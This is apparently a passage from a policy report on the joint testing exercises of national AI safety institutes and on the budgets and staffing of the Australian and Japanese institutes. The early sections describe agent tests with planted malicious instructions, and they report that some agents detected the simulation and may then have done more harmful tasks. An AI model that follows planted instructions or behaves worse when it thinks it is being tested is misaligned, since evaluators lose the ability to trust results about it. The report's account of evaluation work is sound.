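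These problems affect any ranking of languages or models by score. The published results also identify the two models only as A and B, so a ministry could not use them to choose between Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

### Agents are harder to test

The third exercise required more preparation because an agent needs tools, such as a simulated email account or payment service. The institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools into eight languages. If they changed a name in a task, they had to change it in the matching tool too, or the tool would fail. Most tasks came from existing benchmarks, some of them adapted from chatbot tests, and Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud.

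Singapore again ran the main tests. South Korea tried models of different sizes and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Changing the temperature made no significant difference, while larger models generally passed more tasks. France tested another model and a simpler set of instructions for the judge.

The requirements for passing depended on the task. If the user asked for something harmful, the agent had to refuse. If the request was harmless but a file contained a planted malicious instruction, the agent had to not follow that instruction. Other tasks were harmless but risky, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. In that case, the agent had to leave out the password or ask the user what to do.

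An agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. The pass rates of 46% and 23% therefore do not mean that the agents did harm in every other case. The French team concluded that a single pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret. The samples were also small. With 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

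Both agents seemed better at resisting planted instructions in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the agents were just worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A few agents also detected that they were in a simulation, which may have made them more likely to carry out harmful tasks.

The judge models did worse than in the second exercise. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. The tasks were harder to grade, but the institutes had also kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet this time, so the annotators were less likely to copy them.

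Britain, Australia and the EU ran the cyber tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the EU AI Office's role. South Korea, Canada and Kenya helped to analyse the results. The agents had to solve 79 hacking puzzles from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench, while the institutes varied one setting at a time.

Most changes made little difference. Doubling each attempt's allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes) produced almost no extra solutions, and going from five attempts to ten barely reduced the uncertainty. An institute that knows this can stop sooner and spend less on computing time. But the findings may not hold for stronger models, which could make better use of a larger allowance.

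The tests had faults. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as a missing file or a broken connection, in 40% of one model's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong file name, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues warned that such faults may have made the models look less capable than they were. For a safety institute, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a government could wrongly conclude that the model is harmless.

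### Who supplied the people

The two reports name 46 and 70 contributors. The names appear to run country by country, which gives a rough count for each of the five:

| Country | Contributors, second exercise | Contributors, third exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 12 | 12 |
| South Korea | 7 | 7 |
| Australia | 7 | 14 |
| Japan | 5 | 3 |
| India | 0 | 0 |

The lists do not count full-time posts, and Japan's include its institute's part-time director. They are still useful where an institute publishes no staff figures. Singapore's list of twelve people, who may come from IMDA as well as the university, is the best public indication of how many people work on testing there. South Korea lists the same seven people in both exercises, close to the six evaluators that the press counted in 2026.

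Australia had no institute but contributed more people to the third exercise than any other country, including Britain, which contributed 11. It could do so because Data61 and the department already employed suitable people. Japan's small group is consistent with the Cabinet Office's view that the Japanese institute lacked technical staff, although Japan also contributed NII's data set, which people outside that group had spent time building.

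India did not take part in the joint tests, but other institutes tested Indian languages. Canada tested Telugu, and Singapore tested Hindi in the third exercise. Singapore's translators adapted the tasks to India, for instance by replacing M-Pesa, a mobile payment service used in Kenya, with Airtel Money. The Hindi pass rate was about 37%, three percentage points below the English rate. India can use these results for free, but it had no say in which risks the institutes tested or what counted as a harmful answer.

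### What the network agrees on

At its meeting in Delhi in February 2026, the network released an agreed document on the points of consensus and the remaining challenges in evaluating AI, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute. The heads of the institutes also discussed how the network should operate in future.

The exercise reports firmly recommend that testers adapt prompts to each culture instead of translating them word for word, and define passes and failures before they start. Testers should also examine every step an agent takes as well as the result, check that each task can be solved, and publish the number of samples and the uncertainty. These practices make one institute's results easier for another to use.

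In 2025, annotators also could not settle whether a detailed factual account of a crime counts as help in committing it, whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, or how to score an answer that makes no sense. South Korea's team wanted several grades instead of "acceptable" and "unacceptable", which would record more detail but give annotators more to disagree about. Countries can reasonably differ on what they consider harmful, so better statistics will not answer such questions.

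### How far pooling can replace a national budget

There is a strong case for pooling work like the second exercise, in which Japan annotated answers in one language and received results for ten. Alone, it would have needed speakers of Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu and time to read up to 14,000 answers. The institutes also shared tools. Singapore provided Moonshot, Britain provided a statistical method for comparing results, and the American institute provided a version of Cybench. A small institute can use all of these without paying to develop them.

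Institutes can pool their work most effectively when the prompts can be public, the models are already available and the work is not urgent. Translation, annotation, test design and analysis are well suited to pooling, as are studies of how reliable a test is, which a single institute might neglect because they produce no newsworthy findings about a model.

Each country still has to contribute staff to joint tests. Only people who know Korean law and manners can judge whether a Korean answer is acceptable, and they need enough time to do it properly. At least one institute must also supply engineers to run the models. Singapore did much of this work in both exercises, so the arrangement depends on Singapore continuing to pay for it.

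Testing unreleased models is much harder to share. A developer gives access to a particular institute under particular conditions, and may not want nine governments to see its trade secrets. Membership of the network did not give Japan or Singapore the early access to Mythos that Britain had.

To test together whether models can help with biological or chemical weapons, each institute would also need its own secure facilities, security-cleared staff and its government's permission to exchange dangerous information. Britain and the United States have evaluated models together, so such cooperation is possible, but both already had technical teams and relationships with the developers. The network's exercises used public benchmarks, so the institutes gained no experience of handling secret information from them.

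Joint tests are also slow. The institutes finished the language tests around February 2025 and published the full report in June. Britain reported on Mythos within days, but nine participants who have to translate, annotate and agree on definitions cannot work that fast. They could, however, prepare a shared set of tests in advance for each institute to run when a new model arrives.

Vij and colleagues described their exercise as the start of a common approach to testing "frontier models at scale". The approach may suit such models, but the exercise used two models that were already public and was meant to improve the method. No developer had to wait for the results before releasing anything, so a government that wants a warning before release still has to fund its own team.

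## Australia since November 2025: A$29.9 million over four years inside a ministry

Australia announced its AI safety institute on 25 November 2025, ten months after India and two years after Britain. It was the last of the five countries to announce one, but it has published the clearest budget, with an amount for each of the first four years and a permanent annual sum after that. It has published much less about the institute's staff.

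### Eighteen months between Seoul and the announcement

Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and science, and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, presented the institute at a press conference. Both said Australia had committed to it in Seoul in May 2024 (Ayres, 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). This overstates the Seoul agreement, in which leaders endorsed such institutes but did not promise to found any. If the government did consider itself bound, it took a year and a half to act.

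Neither minister explained the wait. Ayres said only that officials had spent the last few months making sure they had "got that capability right". Information Age, a technology news site, reported that the Business Council of Australia and the country's academy of technological sciences had both asked for an institute, so a lack of support was probably not the reason.

A more likely reason is that the government had not decided whether to regulate AI through a new law. Ed Husic, the previous industry minister, had proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. In 2024 the government announced an advisory body to develop them, and the institute later replaced that body, according to *AI on a budget*, Dudley-Nicholson's report for the news agency AAP. Husic lost his post after the 2025 election, and the government reportedly gave up its plans for a separate AI law, though he kept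 arguing for one in public. Alex Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesman, said the institute did not make up for the government's "dithering".

Australia took part in the network's joint tests despite the delay. But the department was still setting up the institute in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and Britain's institute tested it.

### An adviser to the regulators

The institute is a branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, within its Technology and Digital Policy Division. In February 2026 officials sent ministers a progress report. The department later released a redacted version alongside *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), its submission from November 2025. According to the progress report, the institute has no statutory powers, does not enforce the law and does not advise the public.

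The institute tells regulators what AI systems can do and where the law may fall short. Existing regulators are responsible for ensuring that AI companies comply with Australian law, and they enforce general laws on privacy, consumer protection, online safety, discrimination and workers' rights. *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says that the government reviews whether those laws still work for AI and acts against particular harms. The government gave a rather different impression when it announced the institute, and Information Age reported then that the institute itself would ensure companies' compliance.

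The department divided the institute into four teams:

| Team | Main work |
|---|---|
| Emerging AI Risks | Follows new developments in AI and looks for harm that is already happening |
| Technical AI Safety Evaluation | Tests advanced systems and does related research |
| AI Risk Advisory | Advises agencies and regulators, and deals with outside experts and the intelligence agencies |
| AI Regulatory Engagement | Handles requests from other public bodies and tracks what they do about each risk |

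Suppose a new model made it much easier to clone a person's voice for fraud. The first team would notice the reports, and the second would test how easily the model produced a convincing voice and whether its safeguards could prevent this. The third team would recommend a response. The fourth would pass the findings to the responsible regulator and later check whether it had acted. The National AI Centre, which advises businesses on using AI, would turn the findings into public guidance. The institute could not order the developer to change the model, or even to provide it for testing.

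This arrangement has some advantages over Japan's. The institute answers to one department and does not need a committee of a dozen ministries to agree on its plans. It also avoids duplicating the work of regulators that already know their industries. Because one team tracks what happens to the institute's advice, a regulator would find it harder to ignore a warning quietly.

The main drawback is that the institute depends on developers to give it access and on regulators to act on its findings. Its minister is also responsible for attracting investment in AI. *National AI Plan*, by Ayres and Charlton, published a week after the announcement, includes this among its aims. As public servants, the institute's staff can privately warn the minister about a company he hopes will invest, but it is less certain whether they could publish the same warning. South Korea's institute has a similar problem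 with the ministry that oversees it.

### A budget that peaks in its second year

Ayres would not give a figure at the press conference but promised the institute would be "funded to do its job properly". A week later he and Charlton announced A$29.9 million. AAP reported that A$3.5 million was for the fiscal year 2025–26, which ended in June 2026. That leaves A$26.4 million for the next three years, or A$8.8 million a year if divided evenly.

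The government divided the A$29.9 million unevenly. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Portfolio Additional Estimates Statements 2025-26* (2026) lists the exact amounts. Treasury's *Policy decisions taken since the 2025 PEFO*, the list of spending decisions in the mid-year budget update, includes the permanent funding.

| Fiscal year, from July to June | A$ million |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 3.587 |
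| 2026–27 | 10.526 |
| 2027–28 | 7.754 |
| 2028–29 | 7.981 |
| Four-year total | 29.848 |
| Each year from 2029–30 | 7.9 |

The table also suggests that rounding explains why two totals are in circulation. The exact amounts add up to A$29.8 million, the figure in the budget papers and in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *2025-26 MYEFO Measures*, a table prepared for a Senate committee. Rounding each year's amount before adding gives A$29.9 million, the figure ministers announced.

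The budget falls by 26% after 2026–27 and then stays almost level. Treasury did not explain the peak, but a new institute has to buy computers and testing systems, so some of that year's money may be for one-off purchases. The later years, at a little under A$8 million each, are a better guide to the institute's permanent size.

In February 2026 the department was asking parliament to appropriate only the first year's A$3.6 million. The government had planned the later amounts, but parliament would have to approve them in subsequent budgets. Even so, permanent funding is an advantage, because Australia's institute can offer permanent jobs with some confidence that it will still be able to pay the salaries in 2030. Singapore's grant runs out in 2027, and South Korea and India have published no separate budget for their institutes.

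The May 2026 budget seems to have left the sum unchanged. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) listed the institute in its budget statement among the measures it was "progressing", and AAP still reported A$29.9 million over four years in June. In July, Weatherall (2026) gave A$29.4 million in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*. This is probably an error, since it matches none of the official figures and she did not mention a cut.

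In the same mid-year update, the government set aside A$225.2 million over the same four years for a plan to use AI in the public service, about seven and a half times the institute's funding. It also told the industry department to save A$54.6 million on consultants, contractors, labour hire and other non-wage costs. The saving is larger than the institute's budget in each of the four years. The department may well spare the institute, its newest branch, but if it does not, the institute will find it harder to hire outside testers or buy computing power.

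The institute's money is all "departmental", meaning it pays for the department's own operations. The budget measure contains no separate grants programme for outside researchers like the one the British institute runs. The Australian institute could still pay a university to do research under contract.

### How many people the money could employ

No public headcount seems to exist for the institute, but its budget gives a rough upper limit. For 2025–26 the department expected about A$780 million in operating appropriations and outside revenue, and an average of 3,404 staff. This comes to A$229,000 per person, including offices, computers and other costs. At that rate the institute could afford about 46 people in 2026–27 and about 34 in later years. If its four teams were equally large, the one that tests models would have eight or nine people in those later years, somewhat more than South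 Korea's six.

The real headcount is likely to be lower, because testing AI models costs more than ordinary departmental work. The British institute spends about A$120 million a year and has around 200 staff, or A$600,000 per person. At that rate, Australia's institute could employ 17 or 18 people in 2026–27 and 13 after that. Three or four of them would be testers if the teams were equal in size.

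On these figures, the head of the institute has to trade staff numbers against other spending. An institute of 34 people would have little money left for computing power and contracts, while one of 13 could equip its testers properly but would struggle to run four teams. One way to ease this trade-off would be to make the testing team much larger than the others, which would fit the department's instruction to recruiters to look for technical experts first.

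### Recruitment behind schedule

Under the department's timetable, officials were to spend the first week after the announcement setting up a project board and planning the recruitment of a branch head. In December they were to discuss the announcement with senior people outside the department and work out what the institute would produce. At a later stage, they were to begin bringing in technical and other staff and set up the computer systems. In-house testing of frontier models was to start by 30 April 2026.

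Before the announcement, the department already monitored AI risks and harms and represented Australia in the international network. In November 2025 it had one manager for AI safety and programmes and another for AI law and policy. The institute presumably started with some of the department's existing staff, although the government has not said how many. Counting them as new capacity would exaggerate what the A$29.8 million has added.

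Officials listed a lack of interest from applicants, the training of technical staff and the purchase of computers among the risks to the timetable. The institute had to follow the public service's usual rules for hiring and buying, which officials expected to take several months, with a pause over the summer holidays in December and January. The delay gives AI companies time to hire the same people first, but the rules protect against favouritism and conflicts of interest, which matters when applicants may come from the companies whose models they would test.

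When the government announced the institute, Alexander Saeri, who studies AI risk at the University of Queensland and MIT, told Information Age that it would need money to attract talent and buy computing power to test frontier systems. His colleague Michael Noetel thought the choice of leader was among the most important decisions. He wanted someone focused on frontier AI safety who had "credibility in Silicon Valley", since the institute would have to negotiate with AI companies for access.

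The government chose Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist who had led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI. AAP gave her title as general manager for AI governance. In February an official was temporarily filling a post with that title, so Conroy probably took over an existing position. Her background differs from the one Noetel described, but it should help the institute work with the defence and intelligence agencies, which are among its main partners.

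The government appointed the institute's permanent head only a few weeks before a Senate hearing in June. She therefore arrived at about the time its first testers were supposed to start work, or later, and had little chance to choose them. In May the department still described the institute as being established, and in June Ayres said it was recruiting more staff. By then the institute described itself on its website as having "in-house technical specialists", but gave no number. It may have begun some testing by the April deadline, but it was not fully staffed.

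### The exchange in the Senate

Australian senators regularly question ministers and officials about spending. At the June hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked why the institute had so much less money than its counterparts in Britain and Canada, and why the government had not publicly announced Conroy's appointment. He thought the government's position did not reflect Australians' concerns about the effects of AI on democracy, society and jobs.

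Ayres replied that the institute had received "substantial investment" and was only one element of the National AI Plan. He said he had no doubts about his department's ability to give him frank advice and that the institute's capability would "evolve over time". He pointed out that the British and Canadian institutes also sit inside government departments.

The foreign budgets quoted in this debate are not all comparable:

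| Institute | Figure quoted | Amount per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A$120 million a year (Dudley-Nicholson) | A$120 million | The institute's current annual budget |
| Britain | About A$460 million (Weatherall) | Less than A$460 million | Several years of funding from the 2025 Spending Review |
| Canada | A$50 million over five years (both) | A$10 million | An average, with no yearly breakdown |
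| Singapore | About A$11 million a year (Weatherall) | At most A$11 million | Apparently the whole Digital Trust Centre, not just its AI safety work |
| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years (budget papers) | A$7.5 million | An average that includes the start-up year |

Pocock was clearly right about Britain, but his case on Canada was weaker. Canada's annual average is about a third higher than Australia's over the whole period, but slightly below the A$10.5 million that Australia planned for 2026–27. Australia may even spend more on its institute than Singapore does, since the budget of Singapore's centre also covers research on privacy and digital identity.

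Ayres's comparison with Britain was accurate in that both institutes are part of a ministry, but that has no bearing on whether Australia's has enough money. His prediction that the institute will grow is hard to reconcile with his own budget for it, which shrinks by a quarter in 2027–28. The institute could still improve as its staff gain experience and its tools get better, but it could not grow much without another funding decision.

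The question about the appointment matters because Ayres had promised in November that the institute would operate with transparency. Seven months later, the public knew its budget to the nearest thousand dollars but hardly anything about who worked there.

### The case for A$100 million a year

The most ambitious proposal came from Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, on 30 April 2026, shortly before the budget. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, Chaney (2026) called for funding of up to A$100 million a year. The full amount would be more than 12 times the permanent budget and about five-sixths of what Britain spends, but only 0.014% of the A$735 billion federal budget.

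Much of her argument, which also appeared in the online journal Pearls and Irritations, is economic. A government without its own experts, she wrote, may regulate AI too heavily out of caution and so lose some of the productivity gains. She cited estimates that AI could add up to A$115 billion a year to the economy by 2030. She also expected businesses that test and certify AI to gather in countries with respected public institutions. Governments were setting standards and forming relationships with developers, so she thought a country that waited would have to accept rules made by others.

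Chaney also wrote that Britain's institute gets 16 times as much money as Australia's and that developers give it new models early "as a result". Australia had no chance to test Mythos, and she doubted that it could have contributed much if given the chance.

The figure of 16 is correct as a four-year average, but that average includes 2025–26, when the Australian institute existed for only part of the year. The British budget is about 11 times Australia's in 2026–27 and about 15 times from 2027–28. Her explanation of Britain's access is plausible but incomplete, because Britain also started two years earlier, built up a technical team and works closely with the US government. A larger Australian budget would help build such a team, but it could not guarantee that a developer would share a model.

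An immediate increase to A$100 million would also be hard to spend well. At British levels of spending per staff member, it would fund about 167 people, and the institute had trouble filling far fewer posts on time. The government could instead raise the budget in stages, for example by starting from the 2026–27 level and adding money as the testing team grew. Chaney's proposal allows this because it sets A$100 million as an upper limit.

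Specialists at the AI Safety Forum in Sydney in July 2026 also strongly supported a significantly higher budget, according to Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney. People at the forum know the subject well, but they don't represent the general public, and some could benefit from a larger research budget. The institute also sponsors the forum.

Weatherall added that OpenAI alone had spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. An institute does not need that much money, because it inspects AI systems rather than building them. The spending matters mainly because the institute has to compete with companies like OpenAI for staff and computing power.

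### Partners, agreements and published tests

In his speech to the forum, Charlton called the institute "a national testing capability" and warned that powerful models were already cheating and deceiving in ways their creators had not intended. Conroy told the same audience that she planned to deal with both present harms, particularly to vulnerable people, and the risks of frontier models. Weatherall's examples of present harms include scams, deepfakes and chatbots that isolate teenagers. Covering both present harms and frontier risks is a broad programme for an institute of this size. Saeri had asked for a mission centred on frontier risks, which would have made it easier to decide what to leave out.

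The institute relies on partners for part of its work. It is working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, to study the risks of several AI agents interacting. Agents that behave well separately may cause problems together, which a test of a single model would not reveal. The institute is also working with CSIRO on how to make AI systems act according to their users' goals and values. It also works with the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity.

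These partnerships bring in specialists the institute could not easily hire. The Signals Directorate is particularly valuable because it already has security-cleared experts who can judge whether a model would help a hacker. But its staff and CSIRO's do not work for the institute and have other duties.

By May 2026 the Australian government had signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and Microsoft. The institute describes its agreements with frontier developers only as collaboration on AI safety and security, which could range from occasional meetings to tests of unreleased models. Anthropic also has memorandums with Japan and Singapore, but Singapore's did not bring priority access to unreleased models. Australia's institute has not announced any such access.

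In mid-2026 the only tests the institute described on its website were the network's joint exercises, which took place before the institute existed. It listed no evaluation of a named model by its own team. This is not surprising a few months after its opening, since South Korea's institute took 13 months to publish its first such evaluation.

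## Japan since December 2025: 8.8 billion yen and a target of 200 staff

In December 2025 Japan gave its AI safety institute, then nearly two years old, a single large sum and told it to grow from about 30 people to 200. Australia, by contrast, gave a new institute a small but permanent budget. By November 2026 there was still no public sign that Japan's institute had doubled its staff or tested a frontier model by itself.

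### Three staffing targets in two weeks

The first target appeared in a draft of the government's AI Basic Plan, which members of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) discussed on 10 December. The draft called for the institute's staff to "immediately" about double from roughly 30, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). This was a rare numerical target. Some experts on a government panel also wanted targets for public use of AI and for investment, but the government thought it was too early for those.

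The Cabinet approved the plan on 23 December. The final text, which the Cabinet Office reproduced in April 2026, retained the promise to double the staff immediately and set the size of the British institute as the benchmark.

On 19 December, four days before the approval, an LDP subcommittee issued an urgent proposal on strengthening the institute. It wanted developers around the world to entrust the institute with evaluating their frontier models before release. It also wanted the institute to get better at evaluating AI for cyberattack and defence. The subcommittee accepted that the institute would at first have to rely on other public agencies and companies, and would build its own technical capability later. Its main requests concerned resources:

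- The institute should expand quickly from 30 to 60 people, starting with money from the supplementary budget.
- Every ministry should send secondees, and those involved in digital policy should send several.
- The institute should be able to hire experts from Japan and abroad at higher and more flexible salaries than civil servants receive.
- The Cabinet Office should become jointly responsible for the institute, and it and the economy ministry should pay stable operating grants.

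This was a practical list, because it dealt with what would happen after the first money ran out.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi set the highest target on the same day, at a meeting of the government's AI Strategic Headquarters. She told the ministers for AI and the economy to bring together people from all ministries, industry and universities to build a 200-person institute like Britain's. She gave no deadline. The British institute was already aiming for 300, so Japan might not catch up even if it reached 200.

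### Where the ¥8.8 billion goes

The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute, about 23 times the ¥380 million from the previous year's supplementary budget. At the Cabinet Office's exchange rate, that is about £44 million, or two-thirds of what the British institute gets in a year. It is about 2% of the money for AI in the government's economic package, which Takaichi put at more than ¥400 billion.

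The Cabinet Office scheduled the transfer of the money to the economy ministry for 30 January 2026. The ministry then passes it as an operating grant to IPA, the institute's host, which pays companies to do much of the work. The ministry set out this route in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), its plan for part of the money. The money probably goes through the ministry because the Cabinet Office directs the institute's policy but does not supervise IPA.

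Japan's Cabinet Office said the money should enable the institute to develop its own evaluation tools and analyse the safety and security of AI used in Japan. It also mentioned a dedicated test bed and computing resources. The office's specific measures are more modest. In the table, physical AI means AI that controls robots and other machines.

| Measure | Who does the work | What a testing team would gain |
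|---|---|---|
| Methods for checking the safety of Japanese-language output | Largely contractors | Data sets and software that the institute could also use |
| Guidelines and checking tools for AI agents | Largely contractors | Tests for risks specific to agents |
| Research, guidelines and standards for robots that work alongside people | The research institute AIST, under contract | Little, unless the team tests robots |
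| A study of how to evaluate frontier models, agents and physical AI in advance | Not stated | Preparation for a dedicated test bed |

Only the last measure concerns frontier models, and it funds a study and preparatory work. The Cabinet Office has not said how much of the ¥8.8 billion would go to computers or a test bed.

The robot research makes the institute's own share smaller than the headline figure. The Cabinet Office wrote in earlier slides that the institute would do this research "with" AIST, but by April it planned to commission AIST to do it. If AIST does most of the research, its staff will gain most of the experience. The economy ministry drew up a separate plan for robot safety under the same funding programme.

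The ministry's plan for the institute itself covers tools for agents and benchmarks. It runs from January 2026 to March 2027 and is meant to produce one guide, one tool for evaluating the risks of new AI systems, three data sets, one evaluation program and a scheme for certifying AI systems. The benchmarks could cover bias, information leaks, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, agents, robots, and fields such as health care and law. The ministry ultimately aims to increase private investment in AI by giving companies more confidence in it.

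Contractors would carry out the surveys, build the tools, compile the data sets and write the evaluation program. The Cabinet Office had criticised a very similar arrangement, in which the institute published tools that other organisations had made. But an institute with about 20 full-time staff could hardly have spent so much in 15 months without contractors. Its staff could still learn a lot if they specified the tests themselves, worked alongside the contractors and then ran the tools on new models.

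An undated Cabinet Office table lists the institute under a ¥24 billion heading for AI governance but gives no separate figure for it. The heading also covers work on false information, rules for physical AI and assistance to South-East Asian countries.

### One-off money and permanent salaries

The ¥8.8 billion is a poor basis for permanent jobs because it is one-off funding, and the ministry's projects end in March 2027. IPA could offer fixed-term contracts that last as long as the funding, but the specialists it most needs can usually find more secure or better-paid work.

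As a rough guide, the British institute spends about £330,000 a year per staff member, including computing and research grants. At that rate, a Japanese institute of 60 people would cost about ¥4 billion a year, so ¥8.8 billion would last a little over two years if the government let it carry the money over. An institute of 200 would cost about ¥13 billion a year and use up the money in about eight months. Japanese salaries may be lower, and the institute may not want to copy Britain's grants programme, but the government would still need a much larger regular budget to keep 200 people.

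That budget is not visible in the figures for fiscal 2026, which began in April. Total spending on AI rose from ¥196.9 billion to ¥502.7 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. Over three-quarters of it went to one economy ministry programme to develop a general model for robots and other physical AI. AI governance received ¥1.1 billion, or 0.2% of the total.

The budget summary lists two governance items, about ¥800 million for research into the transparency and reliability of generative AI and about ¥100 million for studies under Japan's AI Act. This leaves roughly ¥200 million for everything else, possibly including the institute. As in the previous year, IPA's general grant may also contain money for it.

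The government had considered funding the institute through the regular budget. The request for fiscal 2026 included a new Cabinet Office programme, apparently worth ¥680 million, in which the institute and related organisations would help people use AI agents securely. The final summary does not mention this programme. The economy ministry described its own plan as strengthening the institute earlier than planned, so the supplementary budget probably replaced the request. If so, the institute received almost 13 times as much money but lost a possible source of recurring funds.

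Fiscal 2027 is the next opportunity to correct this, but the requests made in August 2026 give little indication of whether that will happen. The Cabinet Office asked for 155 additional posts, including senior posts in science and innovation, and did not mention the institute. This is weak evidence of neglect, since the institute's employees are on IPA's payroll. A larger operating grant from the economy ministry would be a better sign of support, but any amount the ministry requested for the institute does not seem to be public.

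### Thirteen secondees and a roadmap to 100

In February 2026 Kenji Hiramoto, then the institute's secretary general, told the news site Mynavi that about 20 people worked there full-time and about ten held concurrent posts (*日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI*, 2026). If those ten spent half their working week at the institute, it had the equivalent of about 25 full-time staff. Hiramoto was proud of how many guides and tools such a small team had published, and said people abroad regarded it as very hard-working.

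To reach 60 staff, the institute began hiring AI engineers, mainly researchers. From mid-February the government also asked ministries to lend the institute officials for one or two years, starting between April and July. In April the total was 13 officials, though the Cabinet Office was still arranging the secondments.

| Duties | Secondees |
|---|---|
| Planning, accounts, contracts, personnel and outside relations | 3 |
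| Cooperation with foreign institutes | 1 |
| Industry guidelines, data quality and certification | 5 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Surveys of how people use and misuse AI | 1 |

Only the three people in security might do anything close to testing dangerous capabilities, and they might instead spend their time coordinating with other agencies. The Cabinet Office expected the secondees to be assistant directors or section chiefs, which are middle ranks in a ministry. Such people are valuable to an institute that suddenly has to manage large contracts, and they may free engineers from paperwork. But a headcount that includes them is a poor measure of how many models the institute can test.

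If all 13 arrived and nobody left, the institute would have 44 people and need another 16 to reach 60. The first secondees could leave from April 2027, and all of them would be due back at their ministries by July 2028. The institute would then have to replace them as well as fill additional posts.

The Cabinet Office's roadmap appears to call for 60 staff by the end of fiscal 2026 (March 2027) and 100 by the end of fiscal 2028 (March 2029). The increase to 60 was supposed to happen "immediately". The chart does not show the 200 staff Takaichi wanted, and the institute would be half that size more than three years after her instruction.

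Slower growth may be sensible, because an institute that tried to hire 170 people in a year would probably lower its standards or fill its posts with administrators. The roadmap calls for the institute to build an evaluation environment first and then carry out evaluations, including tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It needs some experienced evaluators at the start to choose equipment and train later recruits.

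It is unclear how far the expansion has progressed. The latest public official count seems to be the Cabinet Office's figure of 31, published in April. That was before most of the secondees could have arrived, so the number was probably higher by the autumn.

J-AISI's July overview showed three teams, down from six: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. Suguru Nishimura had become secretary general, and Hiramoto remained as one of three deputy directors. Combining evaluation and research in one team could make testing more central to the institute's work, but the overview does not give the team's headcount.

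### Higher pay and a change in the law

Early in 2026, the Cabinet Office responded to the LDP's request for higher salaries by assigning the economy ministry and IPA to change IPA's pay rules. Neither seems to have published a new salary scale for the institute, so it is not known whether IPA can now compete on pay with technology companies, or even with the British institute.

Pay is only part of the problem. When a government working group discussed the institute, one member warned that even companies lose the AI specialists they train to better-paying employers, and said specialists needed a proper career path. The Cabinet Office's April plan accordingly aims to make time at the institute useful for a researcher's career. This could attract people who would not take a permanent government job, such as university researchers who want access to models and problems they cannot study elsewhere.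 The institute would have to let them publish at least some of their work.

The government also does not appear to have carried out the proposal to make the Cabinet Office jointly responsible for the institute. This requires a change in the law, which the Cabinet Office said it needed to consider by the end of spring. In July the institute still described its secretariat as part of IPA, under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. In November Takaichi said the government was reviewing the AI Act and related rules, according to the news site ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026), but she did not mention in her published statement who should supervise the institute.

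Joint responsibility could give the institute a second source of regular funding and make the Cabinet Office answerable for the tasks it assigns. The office can provide money without joint responsibility, as it did with the transfer in January, though only through the economy ministry. But the institute already has trouble acting quickly because so many bodies take part in its decisions, and another supervising ministry would make this worse unless the government simplified the committees at the same time.

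### More work before the new staff arrived

The Cabinet Office presented its plan to strengthen the institute on 7 April 2026, the same day Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's announcement directly prompted a change in Japanese policy, according to the South Korean newspaper Asia Today's *‘해킹하는 AI’ 등장 日 비상* (2026). Japan had relied mainly on guidelines and self-regulation by companies, but more people now doubted that this was enough.

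On 14 July, the Cabinet approved a revised plan, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The government wanted the institute to evaluate frontier AI proactively to prevent threats to national security. The institute was also to examine how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence, and to collect and share information about incidents and weaknesses in AI systems. Ministries would use the results to improve their rules and operations.

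In the new plan, the government claimed that it had already strengthened the institute, but it did not mention doubling the staff, as it had promised to do. It probably would have mentioned this if it had kept the promise. It promised only to "expand staffing" by recruiting people with technical expertise, and it still had to prepare the institute's evaluation environment.

These duties came on top of an already long list. In April the Cabinet Office wanted the institute to:

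- write guidelines for agents, robots and particular industries, and update the existing ones
- develop benchmarks for health care, robotics, finance and education
- contribute to international standards and a system for certifying AI products
- give technical help to government investigations under the AI Act, for example into deepfakes or discrimination in hiring
- help organise the response to serious AI incidents

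One member of the working group asked how much the institute could do with its present resources. Another wanted the government to set deadlines and decide what could be achieved by each one, and suggested that the Cabinet Office's AI staff could explain AI risks to the public if the institute was too busy. There was also some doubt about the institute's role in national security, where one member thought it should provide technical support.

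Others wanted to concentrate more work in the institute. One member argued that Japan had too few specialists to handle the concerns of the public, companies and the government separately, and preferred to combine this work. Another thought the institute needed strengthening with people and budgets now scattered among different organisations. This would help if the people and budgets moved with the duties, but the published plans are much more specific about the duties than about the people and budgets.

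The Cabinet Office hopes to combine the best of the three foreign strategies it identified: testing inside government, regulation, and cooperation with researchers and companies. Japan has good reasons to want all three, particularly since it uses foreign models and has strong industries of its own. However, an institute that is trying to reach 60 people cannot do all three well at once. Given the government's concern about Mythos, it would make sense to have a small group of staff work only on evaluations, and to let the ministries write more of the guidelines for their own industries.

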